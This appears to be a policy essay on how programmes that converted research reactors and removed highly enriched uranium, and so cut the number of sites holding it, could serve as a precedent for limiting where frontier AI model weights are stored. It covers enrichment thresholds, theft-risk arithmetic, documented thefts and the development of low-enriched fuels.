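# Reducing the sites that hold highly enriched uranium as a precedent for limiting copies of frontier AI weights

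## What highly enriched uranium and model weights are, and why both are guarded against theft

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium in which the isotope U-235 makes up at least 20 percent. It is a compact and powerful reactor fuel and one of the few materials usable in a nuclear weapon. From the 1950s onwards the United States and the Soviet Union, and later China, supplied it to research reactors abroad, many of them at universities. Since 1978 governments have been reversing this by supporting conversion (changing a reactor so that it runs on less enriched fuel) and removal (shipping the HEU to a more secure site, usually in the country that supplied it). As a result, HEU is being consolidated at fewer sites.

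The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers guard their weights partly as trade secrets and increasingly because a stolen model could help someone do serious harm. Governments spent more than four decades asking owners of highly enriched uranium to give up a material they found useful because someone else might steal it. That effort is a possible precedent for limiting the number of places that hold frontier weights.

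### Enrichment and the 20 percent line

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent U-235, and almost all the rest is U-238. U-235 splits readily when slow neutrons strike it, and each split releases more neutrons, which keep a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, calls enriched uranium low-enriched (LEU) if it is below 20 percent U-235 and highly enriched (HEU) if it is at or above that level. It classes LEU as "indirect use" material, because nobody can make an explosive from it without processing it further, and HEU as "direct use" material. Further enrichment takes a plant that a state might own but a terrorist group almost certainly would not, so 20 percent is roughly the level above which a thief could use the uranium in a weapon.

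The amount of uranium needed for a weapon falls steeply but smoothly as enrichment rises, with no abrupt change at 20 percent, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a study by the main US scientific advisory body. The US Atomic Energy Commission introduced the 20 percent figure in 1954, and later analysis gave it a better justification. Someone could make a weapon from reactor fuel by extracting the U-235 or by separating the plutonium that forms when U-238 absorbs neutrons. Lowering the enrichment makes the U-235 harder to use in a weapon but increases the amount of plutonium produced. A 40-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year. A similar reactor running on weapon-grade uranium, enriched above 90 percent, makes less than 100 grams but consumes about 30 kg of fresh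 HEU. The combined danger from uranium and plutonium is lowest at around 20 percent.

Engineers therefore aim just under the 20 percent line, typically at 19.75 percent, which also minimizes the loss of reactor performance. Fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 percent is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and it is the usual replacement in a converted reactor. A state with an enrichment plant could still raise it to weapon grade in a short time, as the National Academies acknowledge, so conversion protects mainly against people who have no such plant.

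The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For HEU, this is 25 kg of contained U-235, which allows for losses in processing. Inspectors use the figure to decide how large a diversion they must be able to detect.

The other threshold, which determines the guards and fences a site needs, is lower. *Appendix M to Part 110*, a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduces the international categories of physical protection. Fresh HEU falls into Category I, the strictest, once a site holds 5 kg of U-235, a fifth of a significant quantity. Category II begins above 1 kg and Category III above 15 grams. Under the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*, only the U-235 in the uranium counts toward the 5 kg, so a site reaches Category I with 6.25 kg of uranium at 80 percent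 enrichment or 25 kg at 20 percent. No amount of LEU puts a site in Category I. A reactor operator who converts to LEU and sends the HEU away can therefore leave Category I, provided the site keeps no other weapons-usable material.

Fuel fresh from a reactor core is so radioactive that it is dangerous to handle, and the rules let a site protect it one category lower while the radiation stays above a set dose. The IAEA estimates that turning HEU metal into weapon components would take 7 to 10 days, compared with one to three months for HEU in irradiated fuel. But *The Final Stretch* (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, 2021) notes that within months, spent HEU fuel can stop emitting enough radiation to incapacitate a thief, so a reactor that shut down years ago may still hold material worth stealing.

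### How weapons-usable fuel reached universities

President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in 1953, offering other countries American nuclear technology for civilian use. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the United States offered to export research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes instead of electricity. The fuel it offered was enriched to 20 percent, which soon limited designers who wanted more powerful reactors. In 1958 the United States began exporting HEU, mainly to improve the reactors' performance. Some reactors switched from the weaker fuel to HEU, a change that later programmes would try to reverse.

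The Soviet Union ran a similar programme, mostly within its own bloc. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a US government paper from 1960, also records a research reactor for Yugoslavia and another, with training, for the United Arab Republic, then the union of Egypt and Syria. The Soviet Union fuelled its own reactors with weapon-grade uranium but limited exports to 80 percent enrichment, still far above the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium.

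Argonne National Laboratory (2022), the US laboratory that has done much of the conversion work, says Eisenhower's speech led to hundreds of research reactors in more than three dozen countries, including Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Ghana and Jamaica. Breaking Energy, a trade publication summarising a 2014 report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put HEU exports from the United States alone at about 22,600 kg since 1957, spread over 35 countries.

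The National Academies put civilian HEU worldwide at slightly more than 60 tons in 2015 and military stocks at 20 times that. But they argue that the total matters less than the vulnerability of any single quantity large enough for a bomb, and civilian HEU often had weaker protection. Many research reactors were small and had less money than military installations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research Reactors Fueled by Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU)* (2004) counted more than 100 HEU-fueled research reactors still operating, many of them in academic or industrial settings with inadequate security.

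### From India's test to the Global Threat Reduction Initiative

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes, and the test made exporters question how else their customers might use what they had bought. The following year the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common rules. In 1978 the United States began the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme, which first aimed to end US exports of HEU. The Soviet Union started a similar effort for the reactors it had supplied, in 1980 according to the National Academies, or in 1978 according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017). Its first step was to lower fuel enrichment to 36 percent, which is still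 HEU.

These early programmes arose mainly from the worry that governments might divert fuel they had lawfully received. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, attention shifted to groups that might steal it. Reactors in friendly countries with impeccable treaty records had been a low priority, but those with weak security now became a high priority, including reactors at American universities.

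Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI) at the IAEA in Vienna on 26 May 2004. In the speech, which the State Department published as *U.S. Wants to Intensify Global Nuclear Security Efforts* (2004), he promised more than $450 million and said that the work would start with the most dangerous and least secure material. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a July report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 39 of the 105 reactors on the American target list had converted after a quarter of a century. A second GAO report, published under the same title in November, found that 11 of the 34 countries whose American HEU was eligible for return had sent all of it back.

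The Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI) brought scattered programmes under one office. The National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *GTRI* (2012) lists the office's three tasks as convert, remove and protect. The first two take highly enriched uranium out of civilian use. The third covers material that stays where it is, along with radioactive sources that could be used in a "dirty bomb" but could not produce a nuclear explosion.

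| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States starts the reduced-enrichment programme for foreign reactors that it supplies, and extends it to American reactors in the 1980s |
| 1992 | Congress restricts HEU exports to operators who commit to convert |
| 1996 | The United States begins its current programme of taking back fuel that it had supplied |
| 2002 | Russia begins taking back Soviet-supplied HEU |
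| 2004 | The United States launches GTRI |
| 2005 | Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin pledge LEU fuel for any reactor of US or Russian design whose operator is willing to convert |
| Fiscal 2016 | The US budget request drops GTRI and divides its work between two offices |

The last change separated removing material from guarding it. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Nonproliferation Budget Gets Boost* reported that parts of GTRI went to an office called Material Management and Minimization and other parts to one called Global Material Security. NNSA still assigns conversion and removal to the first office and the prevention of theft at working sites to the second. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* puts the number of converted research reactors at 104, although that figure includes reactors that shut down instead of converting.

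### What weights are and what a thief gains

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple processing units. A weight is the strength of a connection between units. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data, staff and computing.

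Training leaves the developer with a set of files. RAND (2024), a study of weight security by the American research organisation, put the size of frontier weights in the terabytes, which is large for a download but fits on a few ordinary disks. Using the files to answer a request is called inference, and a single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training did.

Customers normally have no access to the weights. They send requests over the internet to a data centre that holds a copy, and the developer can filter requests and responses, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights avoids these safeguards because they are part of the system around the model. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and this training is reflected in the weights, but a thief could weaken it with more post-training, which needs far less computing than pre-training. RAND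 concluded that to use a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring", a thief would also need only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference. The architecture, meaning the layout of the network, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them.

Stealing HEU or model weights lets a thief skip the hardest step. Almost no group other than a state can enrich uranium, and only a few organisations can train a frontier model, but the stolen material is already enriched and the stolen weights are already trained. This is the best reason to take the comparison seriously, and it explains why protection concentrates on these two assets even though a weapon or an AI service needs much else.

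Weights also resemble uranium in being a distinct thing kept in a specific place, unlike much of what AI developers want to keep secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that research know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. Closing a few data centres would do little to contain this know-how.

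The official thresholds for uranium have no real equivalent for AI weights. A reactor with 500 grams of HEU presents a lesser danger than one with 50 kg, whereas every complete copy of a model's weights is the whole asset. RAND's scale of security levels therefore grades protection by the attacker it should withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. A leak also can't be reversed. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding the remaining copies serves no purpose, so the uranium precedent can apply only to models whose developers keep the weights closed.

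### The two parts of the question

The National Academies prefer eliminating HEU to guarding it, because guarding never ends and can always fail, while a site without HEU has none to steal. A data centre without model weights likewise has none to steal, but a thief needs only one copy, and any copy that remains elsewhere is complete. How much removing copies reduces the risk of theft therefore depends on whether a thief would have had to break into each of those sites separately or could have opened them all with one stolen password.

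Developers may also be harder to persuade than reactor operators were. Most reactor operators could do their work with another fuel, and the governments asking them to switch controlled much of the fuel supply. A developer earns its revenue by running copies of its model for customers who expect answers at any hour, and RAND says this need for constant availability limits how far anyone can isolate the weights. Fewer sites might mean less capacity to sell, and it is not obvious who could offer a developer something in return.

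## How holding material at fewer sites lowers the risk of theft

*Consolidation* (Bunn and Harrell, 2012) makes the fullest argument for holding nuclear material at fewer sites. It agrees with the National Academies that removing the material from a site ends the risk of theft there, while guarding it can only lower that risk. Each remaining site, and each shipment between sites, adds another group of insiders with access and another possible weak point in security. With fewer sites, a government can also protect each one better for less money. The cost of security later gave some owners a reason to give up their uranium.

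### Why the number of sites matters more than the amount

Bunn and Harrell think the risk of theft depends more on the number of sites than on the quantity of material. Even one terrorist bomb would be a catastrophe, so a store of ten nuclear weapons poses nearly the same risk of theft as a store of 1,000. Thieves will go wherever they think theft is easiest, which may not be the site with the largest stockpile.

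A site with too little material for a weapon poses less risk, although a group might combine small amounts from several sites. Once a site holds enough for a weapon, more material adds little risk. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) judge the risk to be essentially the same for a building that holds 100 tons as for one that holds 10 tons, because 10 tons is already more than thieves could carry away.

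The removal programmes look small when measured by weight, but much larger when measured by the number of countries cleared. By Bunn and colleagues' count, the United States helped to remove a little over four tons of weapons-usable material between 1996 and 2015. In *Securing Nuclear Stockpiles Worldwide*, Bunn put the world's stock of HEU and separated plutonium at about 2,300 tons, so the removals came to roughly 0.2 percent of it. But of the 57 countries that had held such material at some point, only 27 still did by 2016. Most of the material by weight was in Russia and the United States, much of it under heavy military guard.

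### The arithmetic of several sites

A simple formula shows how the number of sites affects the risk. Suppose that there are N sites, that each has the same chance p of a theft in a given year, and that what happens at one site has no bearing on the others. Each site has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year without a theft, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

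1 − (1 − p)^N

If each site has a 1 percent chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft a year is 18.2 percent with 20 sites and 3.9 percent with four. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of theft at a site. When the total chance is small, it is close to the number of sites times the chance at each one, so closing four-fifths of the sites removes nearly four-fifths of the risk. The risk falls further if the owners spend some of the savings on security at the sites they keep. Halving the chance of theft at each of the four remaining sites would lower the total to 2.0 percent.

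Sites differ greatly in how well they are protected. The chance of at least one theft across them is one minus the product of each site's chance of avoiding a theft. Suppose that 15 sites have strong security and a 0.2 percent chance of theft each per year, while five have weak security and a 5 percent chance each.

| Sites (all figures illustrative) | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
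| All 20 sites | 24.9 percent |
| After removing the material from ten strong sites | 23.4 percent |
| After removing the material from the five weak sites | 3.0 percent |
| After raising the five weak sites to the strong standard | 3.9 percent |

Clearing the five weak sites removes almost nine-tenths of the risk, while clearing ten strong ones barely changes it. Bunn and colleagues have good reason to recommend measuring progress by the number of sites cleared rather than by kilograms, but a programme could clear half the sites on its list and barely reduce the risk if it cleared only strong ones.

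On the numbers in the table's last row, upgrading the weak sites lowers the risk nearly as much as emptying them, which weakens the case for removal. Removal has the advantage in later years, because a cleared site stays safe unless someone ships new material to it. Security at an upgraded site can lapse, returning the risk to 5 percent without anyone outside noticing. Bunn worried that after American help ended at Russian sites, guards might turn off intrusion detectors and staff might prop open security doors.

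### What the formula assumes

The formula gives each site a fixed chance of theft, which assumes that thieves might target any site in any year. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, criticised earlier models for this assumption. Very few terrorist groups both want a nuclear weapon and are able to acquire one, and they can make only a limited number of attempts. Adding a site does not increase the number of attempts, so the risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of sites.

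Bunn's own model has the same mathematical form but counts attempts to acquire a weapon or material. If attempt k has a probability P(k) of ending in a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − ∏(1 − P(k)), where the product runs over all the attempts that year. An attempt can be a theft by outsiders, a theft by insiders, a black-market purchase or a transfer from a state. In Bunn's worked example, two groups each have a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, and the chance of a nuclear attack over ten years is 29 percent. Bunn then supposed that better security halved the success rate of both kinds of theft, made black-market purchases 40 percent less likely to succeed and discouraged a fifth of the attempts. The ten-year chance of an attack fell to 14 percent. Bunn presented the inputs as plausible guesses and invited readers to substitute their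 own.

In this model, each additional site raises the chance that at least one is weak enough for a particular group to defeat. Suppose, again for illustration, that a group makes one attempt, which would succeed half the time at the weakest site and 5 percent of the time anywhere else. If the group knows which site is weakest, removing the material from all the others leaves the risk at 50 percent. Removing it from the weakest site cuts the risk only to 5 percent, because the group can try another site. Bunn adds that thieves may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, in which case the 5 percent would rise.

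The formula also assumes that sites fail independently. According to Bunn, sites within a country tend to have about as much security as its rules require, so weak rules can leave many sites exposed at once. In the extreme case, a single cause leads to theft at every site. If that cause has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, the annual chance of at least one theft is 1 percent whether there are 20 sites or four. Independence is a fair approximation for the reactors in Jamaica and Ghana, which had different guards, staff and governments. It is a poorer one for several buildings inside the same Russian complex, and it may be poorer still for copies of model weights that share administrators and passwords.

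### Which sites to clear first

The order of removals matters a great deal because a few weak sites can account for most of the risk. Bunn and Harrell want to spend money and political effort where doing so reduces the risk most, and they first rank sites by the amount of material they hold. Sites with enough HEU for a gun-type bomb, the simplest design, which takes at least 50 kg at 90 percent enrichment, have the highest priority. Sites with enough for an implosion bomb, which needs less material but more skill, come next, followed by smaller stocks that still reach the 5 kg threshold for Category I. Stocks below that threshold have a much lower priority.

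The form of the material affects how easily someone could steal and use it. HEU below 40 percent enrichment ranks well below weapon-grade material, and pure metal ranks above material that needs more chemical processing. Bunn and Harrell lower the ranking only slightly for the aluminium in ordinary research reactor fuel, because a group capable of building a bomb could probably also separate out the uranium.

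They also doubt that radiation does much to protect spent fuel from theft. Many rules relax protection for fuel that gives off 1 gray an hour at a distance of one metre, but disabling thieves during a theft would take 10 to 100 times that dose rate. The fuel also stays enriched. Research reactors often split about half of the U-235 before operators replace the fuel, but this lowers the enrichment by less than half. In fresh 90 percent fuel, nine of every ten uranium atoms are U-235 and one is U-238. Splitting half of the nine leaves 4.5 atoms of U-235 for each atom of U-238, so the remaining uranium is still more than 80 percent U-235. Fuel that starts at 36 percent, the level in many Russian-supplied reactors, ends up barely above the 20 percent line.

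The risk of theft also depends on the site's security and the strength of local thieves. *Securing the Bomb 2008* (Bunn, 2008) reports that some of the research reactors still using HEU in 2008 had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Protection that would keep the risk low in Canada might not be enough in Pakistan, where terrorists can organise larger and more capable conspiracies.

Finally, Bunn and Harrell consider whether the owner is likely to agree to give up the material. They would move a medium-risk site up the list if its owner was eager to do so, and they would not waste effort on an owner who was certain to refuse. This is sensible for a programme that depends on consent, but it means that some of the most dangerous sites may be cleared last or never, and a total count of closures would not show this.

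These rules put critical assemblies and pulse reactors near the top of the list. Critical assemblies run at almost no power and let engineers model the cores of other reactors. Pulse reactors produce short, intense bursts of neutrons, mainly to test how equipment would withstand a nuclear explosion. Both often contain large quantities of weapon-grade uranium, and a few critical assemblies hold tons of it. Their fuel is barely more radioactive than when it was new, and many of these reactors had little work left to do. About two-thirds of them were in Russia. Medical isotope production, which used roughly 50 kg of HEU a year, ranked lower, but Bunn and Harrell still thought this use of HEU worth ending because producers had an affordable alternative.

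### Moving the material and guarding what remains

Material lacks the layers of protection around a fixed site while it is being removed, and Bunn and Harrell consider transport the stage at which it is most vulnerable to open, violent attack. They accept this danger because it is brief, while the reduction in risk at the cleared site is permanent. If a shipment has a 1 percent chance of theft, removal offsets that risk within about a year when the original site had a 1 percent annual chance of theft, and within about five years when the site had a 0.2 percent annual chance. Both examples are illustrative and assume that the destination adds no risk of its own.

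Planners can reduce the risk of theft in transit by keeping each load below the Category I threshold, so that thieves who seized one would get less material. They can also put related operations at the same site to avoid repeated journeys. Reactors that generate several megawatts need fresh HEU every year, so converting one to low-enriched uranium ends a series of HEU shipments.

The IAEA's figures on thefts in transit are weak evidence of the risk to a guarded shipment of HEU. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives the agency's count of 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material from 1993 to 2025. Almost 55 percent took place during authorised transport, and the share was nearly 70 percent in the past decade. But most of the stolen or missing items were radioactive sources used in industry and medicine, which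 thieves may want for resale or scrap. As of 2006, Bunn knew of no confirmed case in which terrorists had attacked a nuclear site or shipment with the clear aim of stealing weapons or material.

The site that receives the material has to be secure, because it now holds more. If it already held enough for many bombs, another shipment raises the risk of theft there only slightly. Processing is more worrying than storage, since a large flow of material gives insiders more chances to take small amounts unnoticed. The receiving country may also have a high risk of theft. Russia took back Soviet-supplied fuel, yet *Securing the Bomb 2007* (Bunn, 2007) placed it among the countries with the highest risk of nuclear theft, citing corruption, weak rules and underfunded security.

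Intruders exposed weaknesses even at Y-12, an American plant known as the "Fort Knox of uranium". In *Time to Downsize America's Bloated Nuclear Weapons Complex*, the US watchdog group POGO accuses the Energy Department of relying on mystique to protect its nuclear sites. It still recommends having fewer sites, because that would leave terrorists with fewer targets. Concentrating material at fewer sites also has costs, including transport, secure storage and the handling of spent fuel.

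### What the known thefts show

Confirmed thefts of weapons-usable material are rare. The IAEA (2019) listed 12 trafficking incidents involving HEU and two involving plutonium between 1993 and 2018. Bunn's count in *Beyond Crises* is higher, at about 20 well-documented cases of theft and smuggling, partly because it includes three Russian thefts from 1992 and 1993 that are missing from the IAEA's database. Most seizures involved only grams. The last seizure of kilograms was in 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

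One of the three Russian thefts took place at Luch, a research institute near Moscow. Beginning in May 1992, an engineer there smuggled out small amounts of HEU until he had 1.5 kg. Police arrested him in October on suspicion of stealing equipment and only then discovered the uranium, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. He had no buyer, but Zaitseva and Steinhausler, who study nuclear smuggling, report that he hoped to sell the uranium for about $500 and buy a stove and a refrigerator.

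In almost all the known thefts, according to Bunn and Harrell, the thieves took bulk material such as powder, and nobody knew it was missing until the authorities seized it. Bunn and colleagues explain that a plant handling tons of material a year cannot measure it precisely enough to rule out the loss of a few kilograms.

A theft at the Sevmorput naval shipyard near Murmansk did not fit the pattern of stolen powder. In November 1993 a thief climbed through a hole in the fence and sawed through the padlock on a fuel store, according to Scientific American's *The Real Threat of Nuclear Smuggling* (1996). The case came to light when a naval officer reported that a colleague had asked about possible buyers for nuclear material. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* reports that 4.5 kg of HEU was stolen.

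The record supports Bunn and Harrell's emphasis on insiders. Even in the documented thefts by outsiders that Bunn reviewed in 2006, an insider had helped. Clearing a site of material therefore removes a group of people who could steal it or help someone else steal it.

The removal programmes match the record of thefts less well, because most of the stolen material appears to have come from plants that process it in bulk. In 2016 Bunn and colleagues found no programme aimed at reducing the number of such plants. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also describes thefts of uranium from research reactors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Georgia. Converting high-power reactors to low-enriched fuel also reduces the need for factories that make HEU fuel, which handle uranium in the form that thieves have most often taken.

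### Why nobody has measured the reduction in risk

Nobody knows how many thefts occurred before or after the removals, so comparing the two numbers can't show whether the removals reduced theft. Most known cases are ones in which someone was caught, and a competent thief with a buyer might never appear in the record. US intelligence agencies believe that other thefts went undetected, and Bunn calls their number and size the critical question that nobody can answer.

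The known cases do not show that removing material had an effect either. The last kilogram-scale seizure came ten years before the Global Threat Reduction Initiative began, so the initiative cannot be the reason such seizures stopped. In the meantime, pay for nuclear workers in the former Soviet Union had also recovered, and the United States had helped improve security at many Russian sites.

Analysts could try to estimate the risk at each site instead of counting thefts, but they would need the probability that someone attacks a given site. Nelson and Nelson (2011), in *Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons*, point out that analysts often set this probability to one. That is good enough for comparing two ways of defending the same site, but it can mislead analysts who are dividing money between sites that thieves are not equally likely to attack, or deciding where to remove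 material first. In 2007 Bunn found that neither the US government nor the IAEA appeared to have a comprehensive list ranking the world's facilities by their risk of theft. Such a list would have to account for the material at each site, the site's security and the capabilities of local adversaries.

The programmes have therefore had to report things they can count, such as sites cleared and security upgrades completed. Bunn's 2008 assessment treats these indicators as rough guides because they don't capture the quality of the guards or whether staff follow procedures. Bunn still had no doubt that the programmes had made nuclear terrorism substantially less likely, though this was an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. How much each removal reduced the worldwide risk depends on how weak the site's security had been and where thieves would have gone instead.

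## How research reactors were converted to low-enriched fuel

Removing highly enriched uranium from a working reactor achieves little if the operator has to order more the following year, so the reactor first has to be able to run on low-enriched uranium. Some operators converted their reactors within a few years, but engineers have been developing a replacement fuel for the most powerful reactors since the 1990s. Most of the difference comes from how much U-235 the original designers packed into a small core.

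### From feasibility study to new core

The National Academies divide a conversion into nine steps. Officials and the operator first agree to consider it. Engineers carry out a feasibility study, and the operator then makes a formal decision. A detailed analysis then covers the reactor's performance and safety with the new fuel. The regulator reviews the analysis, the operator answers the regulator's questions, and the regulator grants a licence. Finally, the operator buys the fuel and loads it. The whole process generally takes less than nine years.

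That estimate assumes that suitable fuel already exists. Under the US programme's rules, the fuel must have passed irradiation tests, be on sale from a manufacturer, and suit the particular reactor. A suitable fuel lasts about as long as the old one, meets the safety criteria and does not significantly reduce performance or raise costs. The programme adopted these rules to win operators' cooperation, but they also ruled out the simplest solution for the most powerful reactors, which was to accept fewer neutrons.

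One experiment to test a new fuel takes two to four years. Engineers put samples in a working reactor for six months to a year, and often longer. They leave the samples for another six to nine months while the radioactivity falls, then examine them in shielded rooms. Regulatory approval adds roughly one to three years after the last test.

Some operators replace only a few fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel plates) at a time, so the core holds both HEU and LEU for a while. The US programme counts a reactor as converted as soon as its core contains one LEU assembly. The University of Michigan's Ford reactor, the programme's first demonstration, met this definition in 1981. Its operators needed three years to replace the whole core, and the spent HEU stayed on the site until October 1987. The National Academies conclude that the threat from this fuel remained largely unchanged for almost six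 years after the official conversion.

### Fitting more uranium into the same space

A reactor needs a minimum amount of U-235 to start and to keep running until the next refuelling. One kilogram of uranium at 93 percent enrichment contains 930 grams of it. At 19.75 percent, the usual level for replacement fuel, it takes 4.7 kg of uranium to supply the same 930 grams:

93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7

Nearly all the extra material is U-238, which increases from 70 grams to about 3.8 kg. U-238 absorbs neutrons that would otherwise keep the chain reaction going, so the core needs more U-235. Other ingredients of the new fuel may absorb neutrons too. Some operators also plan to run their reactors at higher power after conversion, which uses up the U-235 faster. The National Academies allow for all this by multiplying the 4.7 by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.0, depending on the reactor. Replacing each kilogram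 of HEU therefore takes between 5.6 and 9.4 kg of LEU. The estimate is rough, partly because it ignores the plutonium that forms in LEU fuel and adds some fission.

Engineers have to convert a reactor without enlarging its core, so that the experiments and the beamlines, which carry neutrons out to instruments, can stay where they are. In most high-performance reactors, the fuel is a stack of thin plates, each with a uranium-bearing layer called the "meat" sealed between sheets of aluminium. Water flows through narrow channels between the plates and carries away the heat. Designers keep these channels the same width so that the existing safety analysis still holds. They therefore have to fit five to ten times as much uranium into plates of almost the same size. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*, IAEA engineer Thomas Hanlon likens the task to making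 an equally strong espresso in the same cup with less coffee.

Designers can make the fuel meat thicker. They can also increase the share of uranium-bearing particles in it, but only to about 50 or 55 percent by volume. Above that, the plates are hard to make and more likely to fail in the reactor. Most of the gain therefore had to come from denser uranium compounds.

### Denser fuels

When the US programme began in 1978, research reactors commonly used three types of HEU fuel. Aluminide, a compound of uranium and aluminium, held up to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. Uranium oxide held up to 1.3 grams, and uranium-zirconium hydride up to 0.5. The programme first raised the density of these three fuels as far as it could, then developed new ones. The table gives the highest densities that the National Academies report for LEU versions. Multiplying each density by 0.1975 gives the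 U-235 content.

| LEU fuel | Uranium (grams per cubic centimetre) | U-235 (grams per cubic centimetre) |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminide | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Oxide | 3.2 | 0.63 |
| Uranium-zirconium hydride | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| Silicide | 4.8 | 0.95 |
| Uranium-molybdenum particles in aluminium | up to 8.5 | 1.68 |
| Uranium-molybdenum foil | up to 15.9 | 3.14 |

The densest of the old aluminide fuels was enriched to 93 percent and contained about 1.6 grams of U-235 per cubic centimetre. Low-enriched silicide fuel, made from a compound of uranium and silicon, holds only 60 percent as much U-235 in the same volume. This was enough for many medium-power reactors, including ones in France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Poland. The high-performance reactors needed at least 6.5 grams of total uranium per cubic centimetre, and later calculations put the minimum for most of the American ones at about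 9 grams. Only alloys of uranium and molybdenum (U-Mo) seemed able to reach these densities.

Uranium metal has several crystal forms, but only the gamma phase stays stable under irradiation. Pomper and colleagues explain that pure uranium normally takes this form only above 776°C, but adding molybdenum preserves it at lower temperatures. But molybdenum absorbs about ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium, so designers use as little as they can, typically 7 to 10 percent by weight.

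European laboratories chose to disperse U-Mo particles in aluminium, much as manufacturers already made fuel. Early tests went well, but in 2003 full-size plates in two experiments swelled into blisters, which could block the cooling water in a working reactor. Engineers re-examined small plates from earlier American tests and found the beginnings of the same damage, but those plates had been too small to blister. An earlier full-size test had succeeded partly because it ran at lower power and partly because its jagged, ground-up particles held the fuel layer together better than the smooth ones manufacturers intended to use.

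The particles were reacting with the aluminium around them. Adding silicon to the aluminium or coating the particles reduced the reaction. The improved plates survived to about 4.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre, whereas the failed ones had blistered before reaching 2.5 × 10²¹. The most demanding European reactors require 6.8 × 10²¹, but beyond about 4.7 × 10²¹ the plates swelled rapidly again, this time because the alloy's crystal structure was changing and gas bubbles were merging. In response, the laboratories heat-treated the alloy and also returned to silicide in a denser form. Early results in 2021 suggested that silicide swelled less than U-Mo.

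The United States chose a solid U-Mo foil because it wanted one fuel for all its high-performance reactors, and dispersed U-Mo was not dense enough for some of them. In the first tests many of the plates failed, mostly because the aluminium peeled away from the foil. A thin layer of zirconium between the two solved this, but it added to an already complicated process of casting, rolling and pressing. Manufacturers struggled for several years before they could make the foils consistently.

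NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes the conversion of the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, which has three cores. One switched to silicide in 2024, but the other two needed a new fuel made from U-Mo. A Korean institute turned the alloy into powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome pressed the powder into small pieces and sealed them in aluminium. The work took about a decade. Kyoto had paused operations in 2021 and still needed its regulator's approval to restart when NNSA announced the conversion in December 2025. The conversion is good evidence that manufacturers can produce U-Mo fuel by the hundreds of pieces. But a critical assembly runs at very low power, so the fuel never undergoes the intense irradiation that made the test plates swell, and the conversion is little evidence of how well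 the fuel would last in a high-performance reactor.

### What conversion costs in neutrons

Scientists judge a research reactor largely by its neutron flux, the number of neutrons that cross a square centimetre each second. Engineers predict that conversion will cut the flux by 10 percent at the NBSR, a reactor in Maryland that serves about 30 instruments. The US programme is helping to pay for a new source of slow, "cold" neutrons there to make up for the loss. The operators of the University of Missouri's reactor and of the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) in Tennessee plan to raise the power instead. The predicted loss and the planned power increases are based on calculations made before any of the three reactors had converted.

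Most of the evidence from converted reactors comes from their operators. In 2013 Pomper's institution, the James Martin Center, surveyed 33 operators. A third called the change in flux a drawback because it affected their experiments or commercial work, but fewer than 8 percent thought conversion had harmed the reactor's overall operation even slightly. The survey recorded opinions instead of measured flux, and it could not include the high-performance reactors, where the loss of flux matters most. Still, it suggests that the loss was tolerable for ordinary research reactors.

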